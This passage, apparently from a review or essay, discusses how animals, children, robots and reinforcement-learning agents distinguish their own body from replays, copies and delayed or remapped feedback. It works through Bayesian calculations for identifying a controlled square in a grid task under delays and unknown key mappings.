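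Bahrick and Watson suggest that the babies found the live picture dull because it only repeated what they could already feel, but they say that the preference for the recording can't show whether the babies took the live legs to be their own. Adults don't seem to tune out everything they control. *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing* describes an experiment in which people saw an object that followed their hand movements alongside objects on other paths. The experiment found no dampening for the object they controlled, although people can't easily tickle themselves, which suggests that the brain dampens sensations it has caused.

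In Bahrick and Watson's last experiment, the group average hid large differences between babies. Twenty-nine three-month-olds saw their own live legs beside another baby's and spent 47% of their looking time on the other baby, which is no different from chance. But only three of them divided their attention fairly evenly. Fourteen mostly watched themselves and twelve mostly watched the other baby, a significantly more extreme spread than among the five-month-olds with hidden legs. Some may have preferred the live picture and others the recorded one. Bahrick and Watson acknowledge that the babies may instead have just kept looking to one side.

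### Chimpanzees and their own recordings

Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga of Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute gave chimpanzees a task much closer to the four-square grid. Banguet and Hood (2011) report in *I control therefore I am* that three female chimpanzees used a trackball to steer one of two cursors on a touchscreen towards a target. The other cursor replayed earlier movements by the same animal. When the cursor hit the target or time ran out, the chimpanzee had to touch the cursor she had been controlling, and received a reward if she was right.

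All three chimpanzees scored above 90%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who* reports 99%. They had to give an explicit answer, which is stronger evidence than a preference for one screen.

A chimpanzee could still choose correctly without comparing either cursor with her own hand movements. If the cursor she controlled was usually the one that reached the target, she could pick whichever cursor had reached it. Kaneko and Tomonaga therefore added trials in which the trackball was disconnected. One cursor repeated the chimpanzee's movements from an earlier trial, and the other repeated the distractor's. The visual clues were the same as before, so a chimpanzee that relied on them should have kept choosing the cursor that repeated her own movements, while one that relied on her control would have had no basis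 for choosing. Kaneko and Tomonaga concluded from their experiments that the chimpanzees told the cursors apart by monitoring their own actions.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested only the most successful chimpanzee and either added a delay or rotated the cursor's direction of movement. According to Live Science, her performance fell below chance, which with two cursors means that she chose the replay more often than her own. A possible reason is that the replay still moved towards its target as a deliberate movement would, while her own cursor no longer moved as she intended.

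*Relative contributions of goal representation and kinematic information to self-monitoring* (Kaneko and Tomonaga, 2012), a later study by the same researchers, supports this explanation. Chimpanzees and people aimed a cursor at targets while a distractor cursor also moved. The chimpanzees had difficulty telling whether they were controlling the distractor when it moved towards the target, even though its path didn't follow their hand movements. People did well whether or not the distractor moved towards the target. Kaneko and Tomonaga conclude that chimpanzees rely mainly on the goal of a movement, while people combine the goal with the details of the movement. Their conference abstract, *Relative contributions of kinematical information and goal representation*, connects this to imitation, where chimpanzees find it hard to copy another's movements but can reproduce what the other achieved.

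A replay is especially likely to mislead an agent that judges by goals, because the recorded behaviour was also aimed at a goal. People can make the same mistake. In Kumar and Srinivasan's chasing game, volunteers with a weak joystick tended to identify the computer-controlled wolf that caught the sheep as their own. The difference between the species may therefore depend partly on how good the controls are.

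### Mixing live and recorded movement

Experimenters can make a distractor stricter than a plain replay by letting it obey the agent some of the time. If it copies the agent's present action with probability w and otherwise follows a recording with match rate m, its overall match rate is

w + (1 − w)m

With four equally likely keys and w = 0.5, the match rate is 0.63, and the agent needs seven steps to get the distractor's chance of survival below 5%, compared with three at w = 0. With w = 0.8, the match rate is 0.85 and the agent needs 19 steps. The experimenter can therefore adjust the difficulty by changing w, from an ordinary replay at w = 0 to a distractor that nobody could rule out at w = 1.

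Wen and Haggard (2018), in *Control Changes the Way We Look at the World*, mixed a person's own motion with recorded motion to study how control affects what people look at. In such a task, the experimenter has to decide which body counts as the person's own. If the person has some control over every object on the screen, it can only be the one they control most.

Research with rhesus macaques, which fail the mirror test, has also used partial matching. According to the University at Buffalo, the psychologist Justin Couchman trained 40 undergraduates and four male macaques to move a cursor with a joystick while a distractor cursor partly matched their movements. He wanted to know whether the monkeys had a sense of self-agency, an understanding that some actions result from their own intentions. Macaques can pick out a cursor they control in such tasks, so an animal can apparently match actions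 to movements well without recognising itself in a mirror.

### Why a copy can be impossible to tell apart

A copy of the policy observes the current episode, but a replay does not. If the goal moves to another cell halfway through, the replay continues along its old route, while the copy changes direction as the agent does. An agent that looks for the square that reacts sensibly to events will therefore rule out the replay but not the copy.

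Suppose there are only two squares, A and B. The agent controls one, a copy controls the other, and both see the same picture of the grid from above. Suppose also that the policy is deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same action. At the first step, both instances receive the same picture and press the same key. At the second step, they see the same new picture and have the same memory of what they pressed, so they press the same key again, and this continues for the whole episode.

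The agent learns nothing from any of it. Say both instances press a, and the squares make the movements x_A and x_B. If the agent controls A, the probability of seeing this is p(x_A | a) for its own square times p(x_B | a) for the copy's. If it controls B, the same two numbers appear in the opposite order. The likelihood ratio is therefore

p(x_A | a) p(x_B | a) / [p(x_B | a) p(x_A | a)] = 1

and the agent's belief stays at 50% for each square, however long it watches.

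A wall that blocks one square while the other moves doesn't help, because the agent would see one stuck square and one moving square whichever it controlled, and both fit the key it pressed. Unreliable controls don't help either. If both instances press "left" and only A goes left, the controls worked for one instance and failed for the other, but the agent can't tell which instance it is.

An agent that wrongly assumes the other square moves at random will think it has learned which square it controls when it hasn't. If the controls work 90% of the time and the agent and its copy both choose left, seeing A go left and B go up will make the agent 96% sure that it controls A. The copy reasons in the same way and becomes just as sure that it controls A, so one of them must be wrong. An experimenter therefore can't use their confidence to judge whether either has found its body.

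The agent might still do well in the four-square grid's version of the task, in which nothing happens when the wrong square enters the goal. Both squares receive the same key presses, so the agent can in effect steer either one, and it can take A to the goal first. If the episode doesn't end, the agent must control B, and it can use its remaining steps to take B there. It would succeed in most episodes, although it had no evidence about which square was its own until A reached the goal. An experimenter can prevent this by ending the episode when either square enters the goal, or by asking the agent to name its square before either gets there. A deterministic agent would then be right half the time on average.

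### Breaking the symmetry

The instances can be told apart only if something makes them act differently, such as a difference in what they observe. For example, if each instance saw the grid from its own square's position, their views would usually differ and they might press different keys. But a view centred on the agent's own body may also reveal which square it controls, without the agent having to compare actions with movements.

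An agent can also use private randomness to tell itself from a copy of its policy. Many policies give each action a probability p(a) and draw one at random. If the two instances draw independently, they press the same key with probability Σ p(a)², just as an agent and a replay do. The first time they press different keys, an agent whose controls always work can see which square did what it chose. For the three agents in the table above, this takes 1.3, 2.1 and 10.3 steps on average, respectively, provided their probabilities stay the same from step to step and they remember which keys they pressed.

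Small details of the software can remove this randomness. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two instances with the same seed will draw the same numbers. Researchers also often test a trained agent by having it always take its most probable action, which makes its policy deterministic. An agent could therefore tell itself from its copies during training but not in the final test, even though its network hadn't changed.

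This problem also arises in networks of identical processors that run the same program and have to give each other different numbers or agree on a leader. *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique* restates a 1980 argument by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. If two processors in the same state update at the same moment, they end up in the same state again. If this keeps happening, the two never become distinguishable, so the program can't give them different numbers. In the two-square grid, the environment moves both squares at every step, which keeps the two instances in the same situation as Angluin's processors.

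The remedies are similar too. The network can have an asymmetric layout, so that some processors have different connections from others, or each processor can have its own supply of random bits. The processors must be able to detect the asymmetry. In the grid, A and B are in different places, but this doesn't help because both instances see both places.

### Labels for agents that share a network

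Copies of an agent's policy also occur outside these tests, because researchers who train several agents together often use one neural network for all of them. This technique, called parameter sharing, keeps the number of parameters small however many agents there are. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to work by Tan in 1993 and credits Gupta and colleagues, along with Chu and Ye, with bringing it to cooperative deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Gupta and colleagues made parameter-sharing versions of three well-known learning algorithms, according to *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors* (2018).

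Agents that share a network are copies in the sense used here, so they would all have the same action probabilities if they received the same picture. A common solution is to add a label to each agent's input, so that the network receives "agent 1" or "agent 2" with the picture. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this agent indication and credits Foerster and colleagues (2016) and Gupta and colleagues with the first uses. It also notes that in competitive games, sharing a network with such labels amounts to simple self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself.

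A label distinguishes the agents but doesn't necessarily identify the body each one controls, so an agent may still have to find its body by matching its actions to movements. Suppose the network has learned to press "left" at the first step if it is agent 1 and "up" if it is agent 2. Even if the policy is deterministic, agent 1 can then see which square moved left and conclude that it controls that square.

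This changes if agent 1 always controls, say, the square that starts furthest to the left. The network can then learn the connection during training and find its body from the label and the picture, without testing anything. An experimenter who uses labelled copies in a self-identification test therefore has to assign labels to bodies at random in every episode and keep the labels off the bodies.

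Sharing has drawbacks when the agents need to behave differently. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) found that sharing one network among all agents can harm learning, depending on the environment. Its method groups agents by their abilities and goals, and only agents in the same group share a network. *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) keeps a single network but gives each type of agent its own smaller network within it. Both methods make different types of agent easier to tell apart by their behaviour, but two agents of the same type would still be copies.

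### A robot facing a similar robot

The robot Nico never faced another robot that moved as it did. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, tested this case with TIAGo, a robot with a head camera and a seven-jointed arm. TIAGo waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror, a similar robot and a person.

TIAGo used two neural networks. One learned during each session to predict where the moving hand should appear in the camera image, given the angles of TIAGo's own joints. The other had learned beforehand to judge whether the direction of movement in the image fitted what the arm was doing. At each moment the program added two terms to its running evidence that the hand was TIAGo's own:

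log p(hand position | joint angles) + log p(movement fits the action)

The total rose when a hand appeared where the first network predicted and moved as the second network predicted, and it fell sharply when the hand was in the wrong place.

In front of the mirror, TIAGo at first couldn't predict where its reflected hand would be, so it didn't recognise itself. After about ten seconds of learning, its errors fell and the evidence began to build up. Lanillos and colleagues ran ten trials with the robot in each of ten random positions, and TIAGo recognised itself in all 100. In 100 trials with the other robot, it never mistook that robot for itself. Its network couldn't learn to predict the other robot's hand from its own joints, so the errors stayed large. TIAGo also told itself apart from a person who tried to make the same movements.

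The two robots made the same waves, so their choice of movements couldn't have told them apart. They differed in timing, because each robot waited for a random time, up to about three seconds, between waves. The private randomness was therefore in timing instead of direction. Lanillos and colleagues expect that if the robots moved in perfect synchrony, TIAGo would identify the other robot as itself. They add that people would also feel in control of an arm that always moved in step with their own commands.

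Unlike Nico, TIAGo had no model of another being to compare with the "self" explanation. Its answer depended on how much error its program allowed. If the program allowed too little, TIAGo would reject its own slightly noisy reflection, and if it allowed too much, TIAGo would accept a good imitator as itself. Lanillos and colleagues describe these settings as crucial, so the perfect scores partly reflect well-chosen settings for these particular robots and movements.

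TIAGo also sometimes started to mirror the hand in front of it. The program can reduce its prediction errors either by correcting its estimate of where its arm is or by moving the arm, and seeing the other hand shifted both the estimate and the arm towards that hand. This could be a problem with copies of the same policy, because two robots that fell into step would lose the timing differences that let each tell itself from the other.

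The test was easier than the four-square grid in one respect, because TIAGo never had to choose between its reflection and the other robot shown side by side. Its vision software could follow only one moving shape, so the robot only had to decide whether a single hand was its own.

### Telling a live partner from its shadow

In a series of experiments called "perceptual crossing", people try to find another person instead of themselves. Two people in separate rooms each use a computer mouse to move an avatar along an invisible line, and a device stimulates their hand whenever their avatar touches something. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* describes the original version, in which each person could encounter a fixed object, the other person's avatar, and a lure that copied the other avatar's movements at a fixed distance. All three felt identical. Participants had three five-minute sessions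 and clicked the mouse when they thought they had met the other person.

According to *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*, the set-up was inspired by an experiment with two television monitors, designed to show that babies are sensitive to whether their mother is responding to them.

The lure moves exactly as the other avatar does, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching their paths. They differ in who feels the contact. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* gives the example of two participants, Alice and Bob, who both feel it when their avatars touch, whereas only Alice feels it when her avatar touches Bob's lure. The article compares this to the difference between meeting someone's eyes and looking at someone who is looking away. Participants know that there is a moving object besides the other person, but not that it copies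 that person's movements.

Suppose both people tend to turn back when they feel something. When their avatars meet, both turn back and meet again, so the contact continues. When Alice meets the lure, she turns back, but Bob feels nothing and carries on, taking the lure with him. *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* describes a later version in which the line is 600 units long and joins up at the ends. The lure stays 150 units from the avatar, so Bob can be a quarter of the line away from where Alice is searching.

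Two people could find each other this way without either working out which object was responding. Turning back on contact would be enough to keep them together, which would give each more chances to click on the right object. So the number of correct clicks alone doesn't show that a participant can tell a partner from a lure. A better measure is how likely she is to click after each kind of contact.

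An agent in a grid could tell a live copy from a replay by whether it responds to the agent. If the policy makes squares step aside to avoid a collision, the agent could steer towards another square and see whether it moves away. A copy would move away, while a replay would do so only by chance. But the agent can't use this test to find its own body unless it already knows which square it is steering. A copy's response also depends on what the policy does in that situation, whereas the agent's own square makes the move the agent chose.

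## Delayed feedback

An action delay makes an avatar respond late, which is enough to make step-by-step matching fail. Suppose the agent in the four-square grid presses "left, up, right, down, left", and square B goes "up, right, left, up, right". B never moves in the direction the agent has just pressed, so an agent that compares each movement with its latest press will rule B out at once. But B is the agent's square and responds two steps late, so its third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the agent's first three presses.

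If the agent chooses its keys at random, a press from two steps ago matches the current one a quarter of the time. An agent that compares each movement with its latest press therefore can't tell its own square from a random mover. But if the agent always presses "right", its square always goes right, and the agent can't notice the delay until it tries to turn.

### Inferring the body and the lag together

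The agent can repair its matching by treating the lag as a second unknown. Each hypothesis is now a pair (i, d), meaning that body i is the avatar and carries out every press d steps late. After each step the agent updates its belief in every pair:

new belief in (i, d) ∝ b(i, d) × p(xᵢ(t) | a(t − d)) / q(xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is body i's movement at step t, and a(t − d) is the key the agent pressed d steps earlier. Otherwise, the calculation is the same as without a delay. To find the probability that it controls body i, the agent adds its beliefs in all the pairs that include i.

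Four bodies and six possible lags, from zero to five steps, give 24 hypotheses, of which 23 are false. Suppose the agent presses keys at random, its avatar always obeys, and the distractors move at random. Each false hypothesis then passes a test with probability 1/4. This includes the hypotheses with the right body and the wrong lag, because presses from different steps agree only by chance. After t steps that test every hypothesis, the average number of false ones left is

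23 × 4⁻ᵗ

This is 0.09 after four steps and 0.02 after five, so the agent needs five informative steps to get below 0.05. It needs three steps if it knows the lag and has only three false hypotheses to rule out.

The agent also has to wait for the lag to pass. With a lag of five steps, the first press takes effect at step six, so the agent needs five steps of waiting and five of testing, or ten in total. An agent that also uses the earlier steps, which already test the shorter lags, needs nine. An agent that knew the lag was five would still need eight, so most of the extra time comes from the delay and very little from not knowing its length.

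If there is no delay, a Bayesian agent can act without waiting for the longer lags. Five matches in a row multiply the odds on the right body with zero lag by 1,024, while the odds on a hypothesis with a lag of five have not risen. On average, the agent will be about 98% sure after those five matches.

The experimenter has to decide what the avatar does before the first press takes effect. If the avatar stands still while the distractors move, the agent can pick it out at the first step without matching presses to movements. Making the avatar move randomly during the wait removes this shortcut.

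Some sequences of presses reveal the body without revealing the lag. If the agent alternates "left, right, left, right", lags of zero, two and four steps fit the square's movements equally well. But the agent needs to know the lag to steer, because a square with a lag of five will make five more moves before it turns.

### A late response or none

A delayed avatar responds to the agent's presses and a replay does not, yet both may match the latest press equally often, since each is following a press the agent made at another time. If the agent allows for the delay and compares each movement with the corresponding earlier press, the avatar matches every time, while the replay still matches only by chance.

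To make this comparison, the agent has to remember the press that produced the movement it has just seen. With a lag of five, that is its sixth-latest press. Suppose it remembers only the last five and chose all its keys independently and at random. Its memory then doesn't help it predict the avatar's movement. A replay of similar random presses is just as unpredictable, so every movement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent can't tell whether it controls the avatar or is watching a replay, however long it watches.

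The agent can partly make up for a short memory by holding down one key. If it presses "left" at every step, an avatar with any lag up to five will go left from the sixth step on. Three other objects moving at random would probably each have gone another way by the eighth step. A replay might keep going left too, if the agent was holding "left" when the experimenter recorded it. An agent that may face both delays and replays should therefore hold each key for longer than the longest likely lag, then choose the next key at random.

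A distractor that imitates the avatar after a pause is harder to rule out than a replay, because it responds to the agent's actions. Suppose body A obeys at once and body B repeats each of A's moves three steps later. Everything the agent sees then fits both controlling A with no lag and controlling B with a lag of three steps. The agent can choose between these explanations only if it already has some idea of its own lag.

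### A robot that learned its own lag

The robot arm in *Self Detection In Robots* learned the delay between its commands and its movements, then used that delay to find its body. Stoytchev put six coloured markers on the arm and had it make 500 random movements in about 45 minutes, in view of a camera. Whenever a marker began to move, the program recorded the time since the robot's last command. It sorted these times into bins a thirtieth of a second wide, discarded any bin less than half as full as the fullest one, and averaged the rest.

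With only the arm in view, two sessions gave lags of 1.03 and 1.04 seconds. Stoytchev attributes this rather long delay to a slow controller. He then added a second arm to the video using footage from another session, in effect a replay. The second arm started moving at widely varying times after the first arm's commands, so its movements were spread thinly across the bins. The estimate stayed at 1.03 seconds.

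The program had more trouble when the second arm imitated the first arm's movements 0.66 seconds later. The measured delays formed two peaks, at about 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the program averaged them to get 1.36 seconds, which was wrong for both arms. Stoytchev could have made it choose the earlier peak, but he didn't change it. He notes that animals trained with several delays learn the average, and he considers sustained imitation very unlikely in the real world. However, an experimenter can easily arrange it in a self-identification test.

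For the second stage, Stoytchev set the lag at 1.035 seconds and allowed an error of 25% either way. The program then worked out two fractions for each marker:

necessity = movements at the right time ÷ commands

sufficiency = movements at the right time ÷ all movements of the marker

It classed a marker as "self" if both fractions were above 0.75. The first fraction excludes things that rarely respond to a command, and the second excludes things that move so often that some of their movements come at the right time by chance. Stoytchev calculated the first separately for each combination of joints, because a marker on the shoulder stays still when only the wrist moves.

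The robot classified all 12 markers correctly when the second arm was a replay. The imitator was even easier to reject, because its 0.66-second pause was well outside the permitted error of about 0.26 seconds. So the distractor that had distorted the robot's estimate of its lag caused no misclassifications once the robot had the right lag. The robot would probably have classified an imitator only 0.2 seconds behind as "self".

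Stoytchev also showed the robot its own arm on a television. The robot recognised five of the six markers on the screen but missed the sixth because its colour blended into the wall. The program had to ignore periods when a marker was off the small screen, since it would otherwise have counted these as failures to respond. The picture was live, so it had the same lag as the arm. If it had been a second late, the robot would have classed its own image as "other".

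### Delays in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the present state and the agent's next action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A delay breaks this assumption, because a square in a given cell may go left or up depending on what the agent pressed five steps ago.

The standard solution is to add the last d actions to the state, where d is the delay. These are the actions that the agent has chosen but the environment has not yet carried out. If S is the set of ordinary states and A the set of actions, the number of states becomes

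|S| × |A|ᵈ

A single square with 100 possible positions, four actions and a five-step delay has 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 states. With a ten-step delay it has about 105 million. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed how to turn problems with constant or random delays into problems without delays that differ only in the size of the state space. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each state, but it still has to learn how the actions that haven't taken effect yet will change the picture.

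This solution is for an agent that already knows its body. To find its body, an agent has to compare the latest movement with the press that has just taken effect, but the list contains only the presses that have yet to take effect. Keeping d + 1 actions instead of d solves the problem.

Random delays, which are common in remote control, are harder to handle because the lag can change from one step to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt and Bouteiller (2020) defined a decision process for this case and adapted the learning algorithm Soft Actor-Critic to it. They report that their version performs much better than the original on simulated robot tasks with added delays. They also released code that adds delays to any environment in a widely used format, which would make a delayed self-identification test fairly easy to build.

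Finding a body is also much slower with random delays. Suppose that at each step the avatar carries out one of the agent's last six presses, picked at random. If the agent also presses keys at random, each movement provides an average of only 0.44 bits of evidence about whether a body is the avatar, compared with 2 bits when the lag is fixed and known, so the agent would need four or five times as many steps. Holding one key for six steps avoids this loss because the avatar then carries out the same press whichever of the six is picked.

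Some recent methods let an agent act well without knowing the delay in advance. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), the agent uses a learned model to predict what state it will be in when its actions arrive, for a delay of one step, two steps, and so on. It chooses a sequence of actions for each delay and sends them all in one message, so a suitable sequence is available whenever the message arrives. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also uses a learned model, but for observations that arrive late by varying amounts.

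*Hindsight critics* deal with the delay during training. In an actor-critic algorithm, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic is needed only for training, so it can use information that arrives too late for the actor. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026), the actor receives only a delayed observation, while the critic also learns from the true state that the actor would have received without the delay. The experiments cover eight control tasks with delays of up to 16 steps and compare this method with two others, which give the network either its recent actions or a prediction of the true state.

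These methods help an agent control a body, but the simulated robot tasks don't require it to identify which body is its own. An actor that receives only delayed observations may learn to walk well if it has trained with that delay. In the four-square grid, it would also need a record of its presses. The simplest of the three methods, giving the network its recent actions, is therefore the most useful for self-identification.

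### Coping with a delay and noticing a new one

An agent can cope with a delay without working out how long it is. If the lag is always five steps in training, the network can learn a fixed rule that compares each movement with the sixth-latest press. If the lag is two steps in the test, the same rule will make the agent reject its own square. Stoytchev's robot has this limitation by design, because it fixes its lag permanently after the first stage.

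An experimenter can test whether an agent infers the lag in each episode or has only learned a separate rule for each training lag. She could train it on lags of zero, one, three and five steps, changing the lag between episodes, and then test it on two and four. An agent that infers the lag should still find its square, in roughly the number of steps that the calculation with 24 hypotheses predicts. One that has only learned separate rules should fail. A lag of eight would be a stricter test, but an agent could fail it because its memory doesn't go back far enough.

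If the lag changes halfway through an episode, a Bayesian agent with perfectly reliable controls will already have reduced its belief in every other lag to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. To notice the change, the agent must have allowed for the possibility from the start. It must also distinguish a new lag from changed controls, which would cause mismatches too.

### Children and chimpanzees watching themselves late

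Psychologists have used delayed video to study whether children see themselves as continuing through time. In *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback*, Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996) filmed 42 children aged two to four playing a game while an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. The children watched the recording about three minutes later. None of the two-year-olds reached for the sticker, but 25% of the three-year-olds and 75% of the four-year-olds did. In another of their experiments, with children of around three, 67% passed with live video and 37% with delayed video.

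In *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality*, Suddendorf reports these figures and questions the view of Povinelli and colleagues that the older children had developed a "proper self", one that extends through time. Suddendorf repeated the sticker test with 40 children and added a second test, in which the recording showed an experimenter hiding a teddy bear in a box in the room. If the difficulty lay in the children's idea of themselves, they should have found the teddy more easily than the sticker.

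Children did about as well with the sticker as with the teddy. With the sticker, 55% of three-year-olds and 75% of four-year-olds passed, compared with 50% and 80% with the teddy. Children who passed one test were also more likely to pass the other. All but one of those who missed the sticker on the recording found it when they looked in a mirror. Suddendorf concludes that young children have a general difficulty using surprising information from a recording to work out how things are now.

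A three-minute-old recording is in effect a replay, so the child watching it can't recognise herself by matching its movements to her own. She has to do so in some other way and realise that the sticker is probably still there.

Matching can help if the delay is only a second or two. According to Hirata and colleagues, Miyazaki and Hiraki (2006) found that three-year-olds removed stickers from their heads while watching live video or video delayed by one second, but not when the delay was two seconds. The children may have considered only very short lags, or forgotten exactly what they were doing two seconds earlier. Neither explanation requires a change in how children think of themselves over time.

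Hirata and colleagues tested five chimpanzees with live video and with delays of one, two and four seconds. They put ten small stickers on each animal's face and head. Three of the chimpanzees removed stickers while watching themselves in all four conditions, and they touched their faces for about as long with a delay as without one. They removed far fewer stickers while watching footage of themselves that was more than a week old, even when it showed them with stickers. The other two had removed none of the stickers on their faces and heads in earlier sessions with a mirror and live video, so delay can't have been their main difficulty.

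The contrast with the old footage is good evidence that the three chimpanzees could tell video that responded late to their movements from video that didn't respond at all. It is weaker evidence for Hirata and colleagues' conclusion that chimpanzees' concept of self extends through time. An animal could succeed by noticing that the body on the screen repeats what the animal did a few seconds earlier. This requires a few seconds of memory and some willingness to consider a lag, much as the grid task does.

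Earlier research found that babies look longer at a delayed picture of their moving legs than at a live one. But *Infants' sense of self revisited* (2025), which reports two studies of six-month-olds, describes the evidence for this preference as mixed.

### How delay weakens adults' sense of control

Adults notice a delay well before they stop feeling in control. Osumi, Nobusako and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship and difference between delay detection ability and judgment*, gave 58 people two tasks. In one, they moved a finger and watched a delayed image of it. On average, they noticed the delay half the time when it reached 184 milliseconds. In the other, they pressed a button that made a square on a screen jump after a delay. They denied causing the jump half the time when the delay reached 566 milliseconds.

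The difference between the tasks may explain part of this gap, since people may judge their own finger more strictly than a square. People who were good at noticing delays weren't much more likely to deny control at short ones (the correlation between the two thresholds was only 0.28). Osumi and colleagues take this as a sign that judgements of control depend on beliefs and expectations as well as timing.

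In *'Robot' Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, Ismail and Shimada (2016) asked about ownership and control of the same body. Sixteen students wore a sensor glove and saw a computer-generated hand copy their movements after a delay.

| Delay (milliseconds) | Felt the hand was theirs | Felt they controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| 90–190 | Yes | Yes |
| 290–490 | No | Yes, but more weakly |
| 590 | No | No |

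At the middle delays, students' questionnaire answers showed that on average they felt they were controlling a hand that wasn't their own, though some students may have differed. This is a reasonable way to feel about an avatar in a game, and it means that asking people "Is this body yours?" may get a different answer from asking "Are you moving it?"

The limits also vary with the situation. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment*, a review of artificial limbs, cites an experiment in which people had to attribute a delayed movement either to themselves or to an outside cause. They still chose themselves at delays up to 1,100 milliseconds. The review also notes that unpredictable delays weaken the sense of control, as one would expect if people learn a delay and rely on it.

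Seeing a movement in the wrong direction reduces people's sense of control more than seeing the intended movement late. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, people controlled movements through a device that reads brain activity. When they saw the movement they intended, they reported feeling in control 84% of the time at the shortest delay and 58% at the longest. When they saw the wrong movement, they reported feeling in control only 20% to 34% of the time, and the delay made no significant difference.

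None of these experiments with adults offered a second body that responded on time. People may be much less willing to claim a late movement as their own when there is a better candidate than when nothing else could be theirs. Kaneko and Tomonaga's most successful chimpanzee did have an alternative, and she preferred the replay once the researchers delayed or rotated her own cursor.

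## Changed controls and swapped bodies

Kaneko and Tomonaga remapped a chimpanzee's controls by rotating her cursor's movement, so the cursor still responded to her hand but moved in an unfamiliar direction. An experimenter can also move an agent to a different body, or damage its current body or add a load to it. What the agent has to relearn depends on the type of change.

### Three kinds of change

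If the experimenter swaps an agent's "left" and "right" keys, the agent must correct its predictor of what the keys do but can keep its marker. If the experimenter moves the agent to another square, as in the switching games of De Freitas and colleagues, the same predictor still works and only the marker has to move. Damage can leave both the square and the meaning of the keys unchanged. For example, if the agent's square, C, starts to slip and makes the chosen move less often, the agent only has to revise how much it relies on the keys.

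An agent that doesn't make this revision may conclude that a damaged body isn't its own. Say C used to obey 90% of the time and now obeys 60% of the time, moving in one of the other three directions otherwise. In ten typical steps, six of its moves match the agent's commands and four don't. These moves favor C being the agent's square over C being a random mover by about 15 to 1. An agent that still assumes 90% will calculate about 0.7 to 1 from the same moves, which is slight evidence that C is not its square.

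With real bodies, these changes often happen together. A driver who switches from a van to a sports car has the same controls in a new body, but the car also responds differently to them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) uses a single policy to race 100 vehicles that were not used in training. Such a policy can reuse what it learned in general about steering and braking, but it has to adjust to how each vehicle responds.

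An agent also has to work out which kind of change has happened. Suppose it presses "left", C goes up, and A is the only square that goes left. Either the controls have changed or the agent now controls A. It can usually find out by pressing "left" again. The square it controls will repeat its move, while the other will do so only by chance. Both explanations still fit after the second press one time in four, and after a third one time in sixteen. As with a change of lag, this only works if the agent has allowed for a change.

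### Finding the body and the controls together

The problem is harder when the agent knows neither its body nor its controls. Four keys can stand for the four directions in 24 different orders. With four squares, that makes 96 hypotheses, each a pair (i, σ) meaning that square i is the avatar and σ is the mapping from keys to directions. The agent updates its belief in each pair as before:

new belief in (i, σ) ∝ b(i, σ) × p(xᵢ | σ(a)) / q(xᵢ)

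Here σ(a) is the direction that key a stands for under that mapping.

If the agent knows which square is its body, and that square always moves as the keys direct, pressing three different keys is enough to work out the mapping, because the fourth key must match the remaining direction. If it doesn't know its body, the first press rules out 72 of the 96 hypotheses but reveals nothing about which square it controls, because six mappings fit each square's movement whichever way it goes.

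A random mover also fits some mapping surprisingly often. After three different presses it has gone in three different directions with probability 24/64, or 37.5%. Since about 9% of random movers pass even four different presses, the agent has to repeat some keys, and repeating one key from the start rules out random movers faster:

| Presses | Random mover still fits: four different keys, then repeats | Random mover still fits: the same key every time |
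|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With three random movers, the agent needs four presses of the same key to get the average number left below 0.05, compared with six if it starts with four different keys. But pressing one key teaches the agent only what that key does, so it needs two more presses, of different keys, to complete the mapping. Either approach therefore takes six presses in total, compared with three when the controls are known.

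Holding one key for long is also risky because of walls and steadily drifting distractors, so a sensible agent would repeat a key once or twice and then switch.

The calculation depends on what the agent assumes about its controls. If two keys may do the same thing, there are 256 possible mappings instead of 24. Any four movements then fit some mapping, so the agent learns nothing about which body it controls from pressing four different keys once each. All the evidence comes from pressing a key again.

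### Retraining and searching

An agent can adapt to a changed body or changed controls by training its network further, but on a real robot this is often too slow. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) note in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* that most reinforcement learning methods either don't work on complex robots, such as walking ones, or take too long, sometimes hours.

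Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, reduced the time to about a minute by giving a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 ways of walking in advance. These were sorted by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, and each was the fastest of its type found by a search in simulation.

When its speed drops, the robot tries a promising gait, measures how fast it goes and corrects the map:

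predicted speed = speed in simulation + correction from similar gaits already tested

For example, if a gait that relies on the middle left leg is slow when tested, the predicted speeds of similar gaits also fall. The robot favours gaits whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain. It stops testing when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

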